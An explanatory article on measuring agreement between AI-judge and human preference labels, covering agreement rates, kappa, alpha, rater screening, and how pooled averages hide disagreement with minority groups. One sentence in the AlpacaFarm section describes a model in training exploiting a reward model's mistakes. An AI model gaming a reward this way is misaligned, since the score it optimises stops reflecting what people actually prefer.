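# Agreement between AI and human preference labels across groups of raters

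## What AI and human preference labels are, and how agreement is measured

A preference label records which of two or more responses a rater judged better. Developers of language models collect tens of thousands of these labels to train models and compare finished ones, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The raters used to be people, but now the rater is often another language model, called an AI judge. The developer gives it the same responses a person would see, with much the same instructions, and uses its answer as the label.

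The usual argument for replacing human labels with AI labels rests on one percentage, the share of items on which the two match. But people disagree about which responses are better, and some of that disagreement may be related to their race, age, country or profession. This raises the questions of which groups AI labels match best and whether a high average can hide consistent disagreement with particular groups.

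### One pair, labelled twice

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) prints enough of its prompts to follow one pair of summaries from start to finish. The source text is a Reddit post by someone who met a girlfriend online about six months ago and is afraid she will meet someone else when she starts college. In summary A, the relationship is amazing but the poster feels insecure over a "lack of college graduation" and over other people finding her. In summary B, the poster is insecure because the girlfriend has yet to begin college and might fall for someone else, and wonders whether this is ridiculous.

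A human rater reads the post and both summaries, marks the better one and gives a confidence score. The rater's choice, say summary B, is the human preference label. OpenAI's dataset contains about 92,000 of these comparisons. When Lee and colleagues measured agreement on summaries, they kept only the pairs with high-confidence ratings, which removed many of the close calls.

To get AI labels, the researchers build a prompt from a preamble, a few optional worked examples, the post with its two summaries, and an ending such as "Preferred Summary=", which the model completes with its choice. In the short preamble, they tell the model that it is an expert summary rater and ask it to answer 1 or 2. In the long one, they also define coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as instructions for human raters do. They don't specify in either preamble whose taste should count, so the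 judge is "unconditioned".

The researchers can also ask the model for reasons first, then include them in a second prompt that asks for the label. For this pair, Google's PaLM 2 generated reasons for preferring B, including that A describes the girlfriend as a college graduate. Lee and colleagues consider this a misreading of A. Measuring agreement would not reveal the mistake, because it compares only the labels.

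The label itself comes from probabilities. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The researchers read off two of these, for "1" and for "2", and rescale them to sum to one with the softmax function:

P("1") = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the log-probabilities of "1" and "2". With invented numbers: if the model gives "1" a probability of 0.44 and "2" a probability of 0.36, the rescaled values are 0.55 and 0.45, and A is ahead.

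Then they swap the summaries and ask again, because the order affects the answer. The largest version of PaLM 2 chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first position. The smallest version did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. Suppose the rescaled values with B on top are 0.85 for "1", which now means B, and 0.15 for "2". Averaging the two values for each summary gives (0.55 + 0.15)/2 = 0.35 for A and (0.45 + 0.85)/2 = 0.65 for B. The AI label is therefore B, although the first ordering alone would have produced A.

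To compare this result with the human label, the researchers round [0.35, 0.65] to [0, 1], so probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for B count the same. The 0.65 is the model's probability of printing the digit for B, not an estimate of the share of people who would choose B.

### Where the labels go

Most labels go into a reward model, a second model that learns from them to give any single response a score. For each labelled pair, training pushes down the quantity

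−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where r is the score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If both responses score the same, the loss is about 0.69, and it shrinks towards zero as the preferred response pulls ahead. With AI labels the reward model can learn the 0.35/0.65 split itself instead of only the winner.

The model in training then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the model towards responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the labels come from people, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when they come from an AI judge. In Lee and colleagues' summarization experiments, human evaluators liked the RLAIF model as much as the RLHF one.

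A developer can also skip the reward model and have the judge rate each new response from 1 to 10 during training, a method Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF. The researchers weight each possible score by the probability the judge gives it, add up the results, and rescale the sum to lie between −1 and 1. Developers can also use labels only for evaluation, to measure how often one finished model's responses are preferred to another's.

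However the labels are used in training, the model picks up the preferences they contain. Lee and colleagues warn that an off-the-shelf AI judge may pass its biases into the labels, and that a model trained on those labels may amplify those biases.

### Agreement rate, kappa and alpha

The agreement rate is the share of items on which the AI label equals the human label it is compared with. Take 100 invented pairs of responses, each with one AI label and one human label:

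| | Human prefers first | Human prefers second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI prefers first | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| AI prefers second | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two match on 42 + 32 = 74 pairs, so the rate is 74%. That sounds better than it is, since two coins would match on about half. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, define it as

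κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

with the expected agreement worked out from how often each rater uses each label. Here the AI judge picks the first response 60% of the time and the human 50%, so by chance they would match on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50 of the pairs. Kappa is (0.74 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.48. The judge has covered roughly half the distance between chance and perfect agreement. A kappa of 0 means chance level, and a negative one means worse than chance.

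Correcting for chance matters most when one label dominates. Artstein and Poesio describe two raters who each put 95% of items in one category. They would agree by chance on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items, so an observed rate of 90% is slightly below chance. But skewed labels can also make kappa low or unstable even when the raters almost always match. This can happen in safety work, where nearly every answer may be "no", so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the raw percentage alongside the corrected figures.

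This problem mostly doesn't affect preference labels, because researchers can shuffle which response comes first. Neither answer then dominates, so the agreement expected by chance is about one half and kappa is close to twice the agreement rate minus one. An 80% agreement rate gives a kappa of about 0.6. On a safety rating where most items get the same label, the same 80% could give a kappa near zero.

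In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six people checked whether model responses violated a rubric. The AI judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. The baseline for interpreting that figure is how often the people agreed with each other, which was 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha takes any number of them, tolerates missing labels and handles ordered scales, where a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Its formula is

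α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average disagreement between pairs of labels on the same item. Expected disagreement is the average disagreement expected between pairs drawn at random from all the labels. For the table above, alpha is also about 0.48.

Studies of AI judges report different measures of agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found rates, kappas, alphas and several kinds of correlation in common use. Correlation can be misleading as a measure of agreement, because a judge that scores every response one point below the human correlates perfectly with the human but never gives the same score.

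### Which humans the AI label has to match

How well an AI label agrees with human labels depends on which human reference it is compared with. Suppose ten people label the girlfriend pair, six choose B and four choose A, and the AI label is B. The AI label matches a randomly drawn rater 60% of the time, which is the most any single label could achieve (the agreement ceiling). It also matches the majority vote. Compared with the full distribution, a B label counted as 100% support overstates the support for B by 40 percentage points, while the AI's unrounded score of 0.65 overstates it by 5.

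All three references are used in practice. Each summary comparison that Lee and colleagues used has a rating from only one person. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses two references. It correlates the judge's scores with the average of three annotators, then computes kappa against each annotator separately and averages the results, using a human-to-human kappa of 0.801 as the baseline. Majority votes are also common, but individual people sometimes disagree with the majority. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALTRA-TEST* that even a human would therefore score below 100%, and that one cannot tell whether an AI judge's score is good or poor without knowing how far below 100% a human would score.

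The right reference depends on what the labels are for. Omar and colleagues distinguish work that needs one target per item, and so relies on the signal raters share, from work that studies the disagreement itself. A majority vote suits the first kind of work, but it discards the labels of the four people who chose A. If those four mostly come from one group, the reference leaves out that group's preference before the AI judge is tested.

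In this literature, a rater group is a set of raters who share a recorded attribute, such as race, age, education, country, language or professional expertise. Many datasets cannot be divided this way because they lack such records. Seven of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues used do not identify their annotators in any way. By contrast, DICES-350, a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, records the age, education, gender and race of the 123 people who labelled all 350 of its items. These attributes define 13 groups of between 7 and 75 people, and every rater belongs to four of them.

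Raters in the same group disagreed with each other about as much as the whole pool did. Alpha within the 13 groups runs from 0.14 to 0.25, compared with 0.20 for all 123 raters together. "Agreement with a group", like agreement with humans, is therefore ambiguous, and can mean matching a random member, the group's majority or its full spread of labels.

Comparing agreement figures across groups shows which group an AI judge matches best, provided the reference stays the same. Systematic disagreement is harder to detect because it depends on the direction of the disagreements as well as their number. For example, two judges might each agree with a group on 75% of labels. One disagrees at random, while the other always picks the more formal response where the group would pick the plainer one. A reward model trained on the second judge's labels will learn to favour formality.

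### Ratings are not preferences

Much of the evidence from raters of known background consists of ratings, in which a person reads one text and marks how offensive, polite or safe it is, rather than preferences between texts. Ratings and preferences are related but not interchangeable. A reader who finds a reply offensive will usually prefer one that is not, and developers collect preference labels on which of two replies is less harmful.

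One reason is that people use scales differently. Say one group rates two replies 1 and 3 for offensiveness, and another group rates them 2 and 4. The groups disagree on every rating, yet both find the first reply less offensive and would presumably choose it. Two groups can also agree that both replies are perfectly safe but disagree about which is better, because one likes blunt advice and the other likes caveats. A preference depends on everything a reader cares about, and safety may not help them choose when both replies are safe. When Lee and colleagues evaluated their models for harmlessness, they had people mark each response on its own as harmless or harmful, because so many responses were equally safe that ranking them made little sense.

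Agreement among people varies widely in both labeling and preference tasks. In the datasets Omar and colleagues collected, alpha among human raters is 0.72 for the severity of abuse aimed at chatbots but 0.20 for the conversational safety labels in DICES-350. It is 0.28 for how strongly people prefer one text response over another, and 0.12 for choices between generated images. If two groups differ in how offensive they find a text, that is a good reason to look for a difference in their preferences, but the gap in offensiveness ratings can't be used to estimate the size of the gap in preferences.

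## Comparisons with a single pool of human raters

The studies that made AI preference labels respectable compare them with labels from a single pool of human raters. The researchers treat everyone who labelled for the project as interchangeable. They report one percentage for how often the AI judge agreed with the raters, and usually another for how often the raters agreed with each other. They tend to describe the raters much less precisely than they report these percentages.

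### PaLM 2 on summaries and dialogue

Lee and colleagues trained one model on human labels and another on AI labels, then asked people which model's responses they liked better. They used existing human labels. The summary labels came from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The dialogue labels came from two Anthropic datasets. In one, raters had marked which of two replies was more helpful and honest, and in the other, which was less harmful.

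The researchers sampled 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each task and had PaLM 2 label them. The table gives the agreement rate for four of their prompts. The rate weights every pair equally and does not account for who the rater was.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short preamble | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short preamble, two worked examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
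| Short preamble, reasons first | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Long preamble, reasons first | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

The best prompt for summaries did little or nothing to raise agreement on dialogue, where no prompt got past 72.1%. Part of the gap between the tasks may come from the confidence filter on the summaries. Lee and colleagues kept only summary pairs with scores of 1, 2, 8 or 9, the two ends of the scale, and didn't filter the dialogue pairs this way. The tasks differ in other ways too, so it's unclear how many points the filter added.

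The filter is a bigger problem for the comparison with people. Lee and colleagues consider PaLM 2's 78% good in absolute terms because OpenAI had measured human agreement on the same dataset at 73% to 77%. But PaLM 2 was tested only on pairs that a human had found clear. OpenAI left out only the pairs on which someone was indifferent, so its figures include pairs that people were unsure about. On the filtered pairs, people would probably have agreed with each other more than 77% of the time.

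The 77% is how often OpenAI's labelers agreed with OpenAI's researchers, not how often two ordinary raters agreed. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Their agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons.

The results for the trained models made AI labels look like a real substitute for human ones. People preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to those of a baseline without preference training 71% of the time, against 73% for the RLHF model. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Head to head, the RLAIF model won 50% of summary comparisons and 52% of dialogue comparisons, neither distinguishable from an even split. Raters judged 88% of its responses harmless, against 76% for RLHF. Lee and colleagues also estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much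 as human ones.

Lee and colleagues tested whether higher agreement leads to a better model. They trained two models that differed only in their AI labels. The first model's labels came from the prompt with 76.1% agreement, and the second's came from the prompt with 78.0%. People preferred the second model's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. The researchers caution that this compares only two models.

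However, the reward model trained on the better labels was worse at predicting held-out human choices, at 74.2% against 77.9%. In helpful dialogue, a reward model trained on AI labels predicted 67.8% of human choices and one trained on human labels predicted 76.0%, yet people liked the two final models about equally. Labels can therefore match human choices less often and still produce a model that people like as much, which makes it hard to infer from an agreement rate whose preferences the final model will satisfy.

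Three people ranked each of about 2,000 sets of responses in these evaluations. Lee and colleagues give no background for these raters or the original labelers, and they report no results by group. A head-to-head result of 50% is also an average, so it could mean that the raters found the models equally good, or that half consistently preferred one model and half the other. The raters' rankings agreed reasonably well, with a Kendall's W of 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. But rankings that include a weak baseline are easier to agree on, and this level of agreement is possible even if a minority of raters dissented.

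### AlpacaFarm's real and simulated crowds

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted a cheap substitute for a pool of human raters, so that researchers could try out training methods without paying for human labels each time. They needed a pool of real raters to check the substitute against.

The researchers recruited 34 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and tested them on 25 response pairs. The five student authors had picked these pairs from a shared set they had labelled, choosing ones on which most of them agreed. The researchers kept the 16 workers who matched the student authors' answers more than 70% of the time. Although these workers had been selected for agreeing with the student authors, the job's instructions asked for their own preferences. The instructions told them to consider helpfulness, natural language and accuracy, and then asked, "Based on your aesthetics,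 which one do you prefer?"

The researchers also compared each worker with GPT-4. One worker agreed with it only about half the time, so they stopped working with this person and deleted the labels. Random clicking would produce the same rate, so the worker may have been careless, but a careful worker with unusual preferences could also have agreed that rarely. Showing the worker some of the same pairs twice would have helped distinguish the two cases, because a careful person mostly gives the same answer again. The use of GPT-4 as the standard also matters because the study later reported how well GPT-4 and other models agreed with the remaining workers.

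Dubois and colleagues found that their simulated crowd's label matched the majority vote of three workers on 65% of pairs. A fourth worker matched it on 66%, and a single GPT-4 prompt on 68%. The simulated labels look worse when majorities are compared. The majority of four simulated labels differed from the majority of four human labels on 38% of pairs, or 33% for one of the best GPT-4 prompts. The researchers describe this disagreement as low. Humans score zero on this measure by definition, although two separate panels of four people would sometimes disagree as well.

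The simulated crowd had 13 annotators. Five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The annotators differed in the wording and format of the prompt, the number of worked examples and how many pairs they labelled at once. The researchers prompted one GPT-4 annotator to prefer long responses and another to prefer short ones. They also set the sampling so that the same annotator could answer differently on another try.

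When they produced labels for training, they added more noise by replacing half of the labels with coin tosses. Half of the tosses matched the original label, so a quarter of all labels flipped. This would lower an agreement rate of 65% to 57.5%.

A model trained against a reward model often improves for a while and then gets worse as it exploits the reward model's mistakes. Dubois and colleagues saw this decline with human labels but not with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, so they deliberately flipped some of the AI labels to reproduce it. Of the flip rates they tried (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest that produced the decline.

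Variance here is how often one label differed from the majority of three others from the same source. It was 0.35 for humans, only 0.1 for a single GPT-4 prompt, 0.26 for the 13 simulated annotators, and 0.43 for the same annotators with flipped labels.

By this measure the simulated crowd looks fairly human. But variance measures how often raters depart from the majority, not whether the same raters do so each time. Suppose every rater in one large crowd departs from the usual choice at random on 30% of pairs, while in another crowd 30% of the raters make the opposite choice on every pair. If researchers draw new raters at random for each pair, the two crowds have the same variance. The disagreement in the first crowd is noise, which averages out as researchers collect more labels. The second crowd has a minority with a consistent preference, and collecting more labels makes it more certain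 that the majority will outvote them.

AlpacaFarm's simulated disagreement is mostly random. It comes from varying the models and prompts, from sampling, and from random label flips, and Dubois and colleagues traced the largest share to the choice of underlying model. The simulated annotators given instructions about length come closest to people with steady preferences of their own, but no annotator represents a group of people.

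Developers who just want a good model from AI labels have a reason to leave out even this much variation. In human evaluations, a model trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50% of comparisons with a reference model. The model trained on labels from the noisy simulated crowd won 43%, about the same as the 44% it won before any preference training. The model trained on human labels won 55%.

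Dubois and colleagues report no demographics for their workers and no results by group. They say their feedback came from 13 crowdworkers and warn that it may not reflect broader human preferences. In particular, they note that the workers preferred longer responses, choosing them 62% of the time, compared with 64% for the simulated annotators. A bias like this raises the agreement rate when the AI judge and the human raters share it.

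### From GPT-4 to expert raters

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports the most favourable figure for GPT-4. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of pairs of answers, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Both figures exclude ties.

The agreement rate also rose with the gap in quality between the two models that wrote the responses, from about 70% when they were close to nearly 100% when one was far better. Nearly everyone prefers a good answer to a bad one, so a test with many lopsided pairs will show high agreement for almost any group of raters. Close pairs leave more room for taste, but they count for less in the average on such a test.

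When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. This is a useful check for blunders, but a rater can find a judgment reasonable and still prefer the other response.

Newer models don't always reach such figures. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's answer. Raters saw two versions of the same answer, with the same advertisement in different positions, and could choose either version or a tie. Eight frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, matched the human choice only 44% to 50% of the time. Guessing among the three options would match it about a third of the time.

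The models also tended to differ from people in the same way. People preferred the advertisement late in the answer when it had no label, and at the very end when it was labelled "sponsored". Seven of the eight models preferred the very end in both cases. Taking a majority vote among the models didn't solve the problem, as one would expect if they share a bias.

Ai and colleagues say more than most about their raters, 12 students and researchers at universities in the United States, Canada and China, but they don't break the results down by country. To show that the human preferences are stable, they split the conversations into random halves and compare the position scores, which correlate at 0.95 or higher. This shows that the preferences hold for other conversations, but because the same people can appear in both halves, it doesn't show whether 12 other people would share them.

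Expertise is the only rater attribute that pooled studies often record. Lee and colleagues recommend trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment. Several later studies use experts as the reference, but their results differ considerably.

In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts and several AI judges checked whether responses met each criterion on a list. The experts agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.589. Kappa between the AI judges and the experts was 0.603 for OpenAI's o4-mini, 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Agreement is easier on this task because an expert has already decided what a good answer contains, and the judge only has to check whether the response contains it.

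Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, set a more open task. They recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, and had three of them compare each of 100 pairs of research plans. Each pair contained one plan from a model before training and one from the same model afterwards. The AI judges' agreement with the expert majority varied a lot:

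| AI judge | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50.0% | 0.08 |

The first two rows have nearly the same agreement but very different kappas. The labels are "trained model" and "original model", and the experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time. A judge that also favours the trained model will often match the experts even if it can't tell good plans from bad. Calculated from the published figures, chance agreement was about 64% for Gemini and 56% for GPT-5. The margins of error are about nine points or more, so the exact order of the judges isn't very reliable.

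The same experts also marked whether each plan satisfied particular requirements. The AI judges agreed with the expert majority 89% to 98% of the time when it found a requirement violated, but only 22% to 49% of the time when it found one satisfied. Goel and colleagues think the judges were stricter about partial fulfilment. They don't report whether students and senior practitioners differed.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) has the broadest comparison of experts with non-experts. It covers 11 models and 20 datasets of human ratings, such as how fluent a translation is or whether a sentence is grammatical. On graded scales, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. The researchers speculate that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which models also pick up, while experts apply the stricter standards of their field.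 The comparison runs across datasets, so the effect of expertise can't be separated from that of task difficulty, and the data are ratings rather than preferences. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that 80% agreement with crowdworkers would carry over to doctors or lawyers.

### Where dissent goes before anyone measures it

In most of these studies, the researchers removed some people or some judgments before they calculated agreement.

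| Study | Raters | Left out of the agreement figure |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | OpenAI's labelers, for the summaries | Summary pairs with low confidence |
| Dubois and colleagues | Crowdworkers | 18 of 34 applicants, one worker who often disagreed with GPT-4, minority votes |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | Human experts | Ties |
| Goel and colleagues | 25 machine-learning experts | Minority votes |
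| Ai and colleagues | 12 students and researchers | Records that failed attention checks |

Researchers screen raters because some paid raters click through without reading, and their labels lower any judge's measured agreement with humans. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that finding good workers involved setting quality-control questions and discarding the data of those who did badly. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes two standard screens, which measure how often labelers agree with each other and how often they agree with experts. The survey also recommends a diverse group of labelers for a helpful and harmless chatbot. If people from different backgrounds disagree, screening for agreement removes some of that diversity.

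AlpacaFarm's entrance test illustrates how screening can change a pool of raters. To pass, a worker must match the authors' choices on more than 70% of 25 pairs, which means at least 18. Someone who clicks at random passes about 2% of the time, so the test is good at catching careless workers. Suppose there are also two groups of careful workers, one that agrees with the authors on 80% of such pairs and one that agrees on 65%. About 89% of the first group pass, but only 31% of the second. If equal numbers from each group apply, about three quarters of the final raters come from the first. An AI judge with preferences like the authors' will then agree with the final raters more often than it would have agreed with all the applicants.

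Screening can catch careless raters by using questions whose right answers don't depend on taste. Ai and colleagues asked raters which version had the advertisement earlier and had them submit the advertisement's text. They collected a new record whenever one failed these checks. Strict screening on agreement, by contrast, may not improve the data much. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that leaving out workers with poorer agreement rates "did not help".

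Confidence filters drop pairs of responses rather than raters. Raters tend to be unsure when two responses are close, and another careful person might well choose differently on those pairs, so dropping them raises agreement. Labels from people who strongly prefer the unpopular response remain. The filter can also reduce one group's share of the labels. If people in that group avoid the ends of a confidence scale, a filter like Lee and colleagues' will discard more of their labels, even when their preferences are just as firm.

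Leaving out ties has a similar effect. If a rater finds two responses equally good and an AI judge picks a winner, they disagree, but the calculation leaves that disagreement out. This accounts for some of the gap between GPT-4's 85% and the 44% to 50% in *LLMAdBench*, where a wrong answer on a tie counts as an error. It can't account for all of it, because the tasks are so different.

Majority votes discard the most information about disagreement among raters. On the OpenAI summaries, using the majority label from three labelers instead of a single label raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. That is an improvement if the outvoted labels are mistakes, but voting also hides a consistent minority, and larger panels hide it more often. If 30% of raters prefer the second response, they will form the majority in about 22% of randomly drawn panels of three and about 10% of panels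 of nine. An AI judge that never sides with that minority can therefore still have very high average agreement with the majority labels.

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) includes a table of its labelers' demographics, which is more than Lee and colleagues or Dubois and colleagues provide. The table shows who was in the pool, but to find out whom an AI judge agrees with, researchers also need each label linked to the person who gave it, and enough people in each group to compare.

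When a dataset keeps every individual label, later researchers can see the disagreement that a majority vote hides. But if raters had to pass an entrance test, the people who failed never labelled the main data, so researchers can't see how they would have labelled it.

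## How an average agreement figure can hide a group

Even when researchers keep every rater and every label, one agreement rate can conceal how an AI judge treats a small group. The pooled rate is the average of the groups' own rates, weighted by each group's share of the labels:

pooled rate = (share₁ × rate₁) + (share₂ × rate₂) + …

Suppose one group gives 85% of the labels and the AI judge matches 83% of them. A second group gives the other 15%, and the judge matches 63% of those. The pooled agreement rate is 0.85 × 83% + 0.15 × 63% = 80%, which is only 3 points below the rate for the first group but 17 points above the rate for the second.

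The average weights each group by its share of the labels, not its share of the raters. If the smaller group makes up 30% of the raters but each member labels half as many pairs as the other raters do, the group supplies only about 18% of the labels.

A change that raises the pooled rate can lower agreement with the smaller group. Suppose a new prompt raises the judge's agreement with the first group from 83% to 85% and lowers its agreement with the second from 63% to 58%. The pooled rate rises to 81%, so a developer who picks prompts by pooled agreement would adopt the new prompt.

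### What the pooled rate rules out

If a study reports only the pooled rate A, a reader who knows a group's share s of the labels can still work out the lowest rate that group could have. In the worst case, the judge matches every label from everyone else, and all the disagreements fall on this group. Its rate is then

lowest possible rate = 1 − (1 − A)/s

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

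| Pooled rate | Group gives 5% of labels | 15% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| 90% | 0% | 33% | 67% | 80% |
| 95% | 0% | 67% | 83% | 90% |

If the AI judge agrees with 80% of all labels, it disagrees with the other 20%. It could therefore disagree with every label from a group that contributes 15% of the total. This is unlikely in practice, but the pooled rate alone doesn't rule it out.

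### Contested items

A judge can also have a high agreement rate with a group yet never side with it when the groups disagree. In a hypothetical example, everyone within each group agrees, and the two groups prefer the same response on 90% of pairs. They prefer different responses on the other 10%, the contested items. The larger group again provides 85% of the labels, and the AI judge always sides with it.

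The judge then matches the larger group on 100% of pairs and the smaller group on 90%, for a pooled rate of 98.5%. Although all three figures look excellent, the groups disagree on 100 of every 1,000 pairs, and the judge matches the larger group on all 100.

The highest possible score here is 98.5%, which a judge gets by siding with the larger group on every contested item. A judge that sided with each group on half of those items would score 95%, so choosing the judge with the best pooled agreement means choosing the one that ignores the smaller group. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a judge that followed only the larger group could pass their test of pooled agreement.

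Comparing the judge with the majority vote of three random raters raises the figure further, to 99.4%, because the smaller group wins the vote on only about 6% of contested items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured the effect on real labels, keeping the texts, instructions and AI labels fixed. Replacing individual human labels with their majority vote raised Krippendorff's alpha between models and humans by 0.08 on average, partly because voting removes noise.

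An obvious remedy is to report separately which group the judge agrees with on contested items. This takes many raters, because small panels can make items look contested when they aren't. Suppose 70% of each group prefers the first response on every pair, so the groups don't differ. With three raters from each group, the two majorities would still differ on about 34% of pairs. With 21 raters from each, they would differ on about 5%.

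*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models with human raters on four tasks and found no clear tendency for the models to agree more with any gender, race or level of education. Where a model was significantly more likely to agree with one group than another, the probabilities were between 0.46 and 0.55.

### The agreement ceiling

Members of real groups also disagree among themselves, which limits how often any single label can match a randomly drawn member. If a share p of a group prefers the first response, the limit for that item is max(p, 1 − p). The group's agreement ceiling is the average of these limits over all items.

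Suppose that on every item, 90% of group A and 70% of group B agree with their group's majority. In the first case below, the judge agrees with both majorities on every item. In the second, it disagrees with group A's majority on a quarter of the items.

| Case | Group | Ceiling | Items where the judge follows the group's majority | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 90% | 100% | 90% |
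| 1 | B | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| 2 | A | 90% | 75% | 70% |
| 2 | B | 70% | 100% | 70% |

The first case shows a 20-point gap, although no judge giving one label per item could have agreed with group B more often. The second case shows no gap, although on a quarter of items the judge picks the response that 90% of group A rejects. Its agreement rate with that group is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%. Correcting for chance doesn't reveal the problem, because kappa in the second case is about 0.4 for both groups if each response is equally likely to come first.

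The shortfall, which is the ceiling minus the agreement rate, distinguishes these cases. It is zero for both groups in the first case and 20 points for group A in the second. This matters in real data too. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) found that models match raters more often when members of the raters' own group agree with one another.

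Knowing the larger group's ceiling also narrows the range of possible agreement rates for a hidden group. If the pooled rate is 80% and the smaller group's share is 15%, the smaller group's rate could be zero. But if the ceiling means the judge can match the larger group at most 85% of the time, the smaller group's rate must be at least (0.80 − 0.85 × 0.85)/0.15, or about 52%.

A judge can agree with human raters more often than two raters agree with each other, although many studies treat the human rate as the ceiling. When 70% of a group prefers one response, two random members agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a judge that always picks the majority's choice matches a random member 70% of the time. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two noisy annotators and trained a simple model on their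 labels. Kappa was 0.16 between the two annotators and about 0.35 between the model and the annotators.

In MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with experts on 85% of pairs of answers, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. If two randomly chosen raters agree 81% of the time, the highest average agreement a judge could reach with the raters is somewhere between 81% and 89%, depending on how their disagreements are spread over the items. GPT-4 could have been at that ceiling or several points below it. A judge that reliably picks the popular answer would be expected to beat the human rate, so beating it is no evidence that the judge represents the people who prefer the other answer.

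Finding the ceiling is equivalent to finding the lowest possible error rate, which is the average of min(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability that a rater chooses a given label. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposed a direct method for estimating this rate, in which researchers replace p with the share of raters who chose that label. But Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that with a limited number of raters this method tends to underestimate the error, and so to overestimate the ceiling. The bias is largest on items where raters are almost evenly split.

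With three raters per item and a true split of 70 to 30, the estimated ceiling averages 79%. If the raters choose at random, it averages 75%. A group with three raters per item will therefore seem to fall further short of its ceiling than a group with 50 per item, even if the judge agrees equally often with both. Researchers can avoid this by drawing the same number of raters per item from each group before comparing them.

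### Noise and systematic divergence

An AI judge that disagrees with a group on 10% of pairs may disagree at random or in a consistent direction. For example, a group might label 10,000 pairs and, in 1,000 of them, prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar responses. A judge that makes random errors on 10% of all pairs would pick the shorter response in about 900 of those 1,000. A judge that picks the longer response in all 1,000 and matches the group on the other 9,000 would also agree with the group 90% of the time.

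Only the first judge's errors average out as labels accumulate. To tell the judges apart, researchers can sort each judge's disagreements by length, tone or topic and check whether the disagreements tend to go in the same direction.

Human labels also contain noise. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) try to separate raters' stable opinions from their slips. They define a rater's primary label as the one the rater would give most often if asked the same question many times. They estimate how often raters depart from it by using questions that the raters answered more than once, or a statistical approximation when a dataset has no repeats.

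If a question has two options and raters depart from their primary label 10% of the time, two answers from the same rater to that question match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Researchers can observe the 82% and calculate the 10% from it.

These slips alone can produce a gap between groups. Suppose the AI judge matches 80% of primary labels in both groups, but raters slip 5% of the time in one group and 15% in the other. Observed agreement will be 77% in the first group and 71% in the second. The second group's preferences might be no further from the judge's than the first group's, and its raters might have slipped more because they had a worse interface, less time or instructions in a second language.

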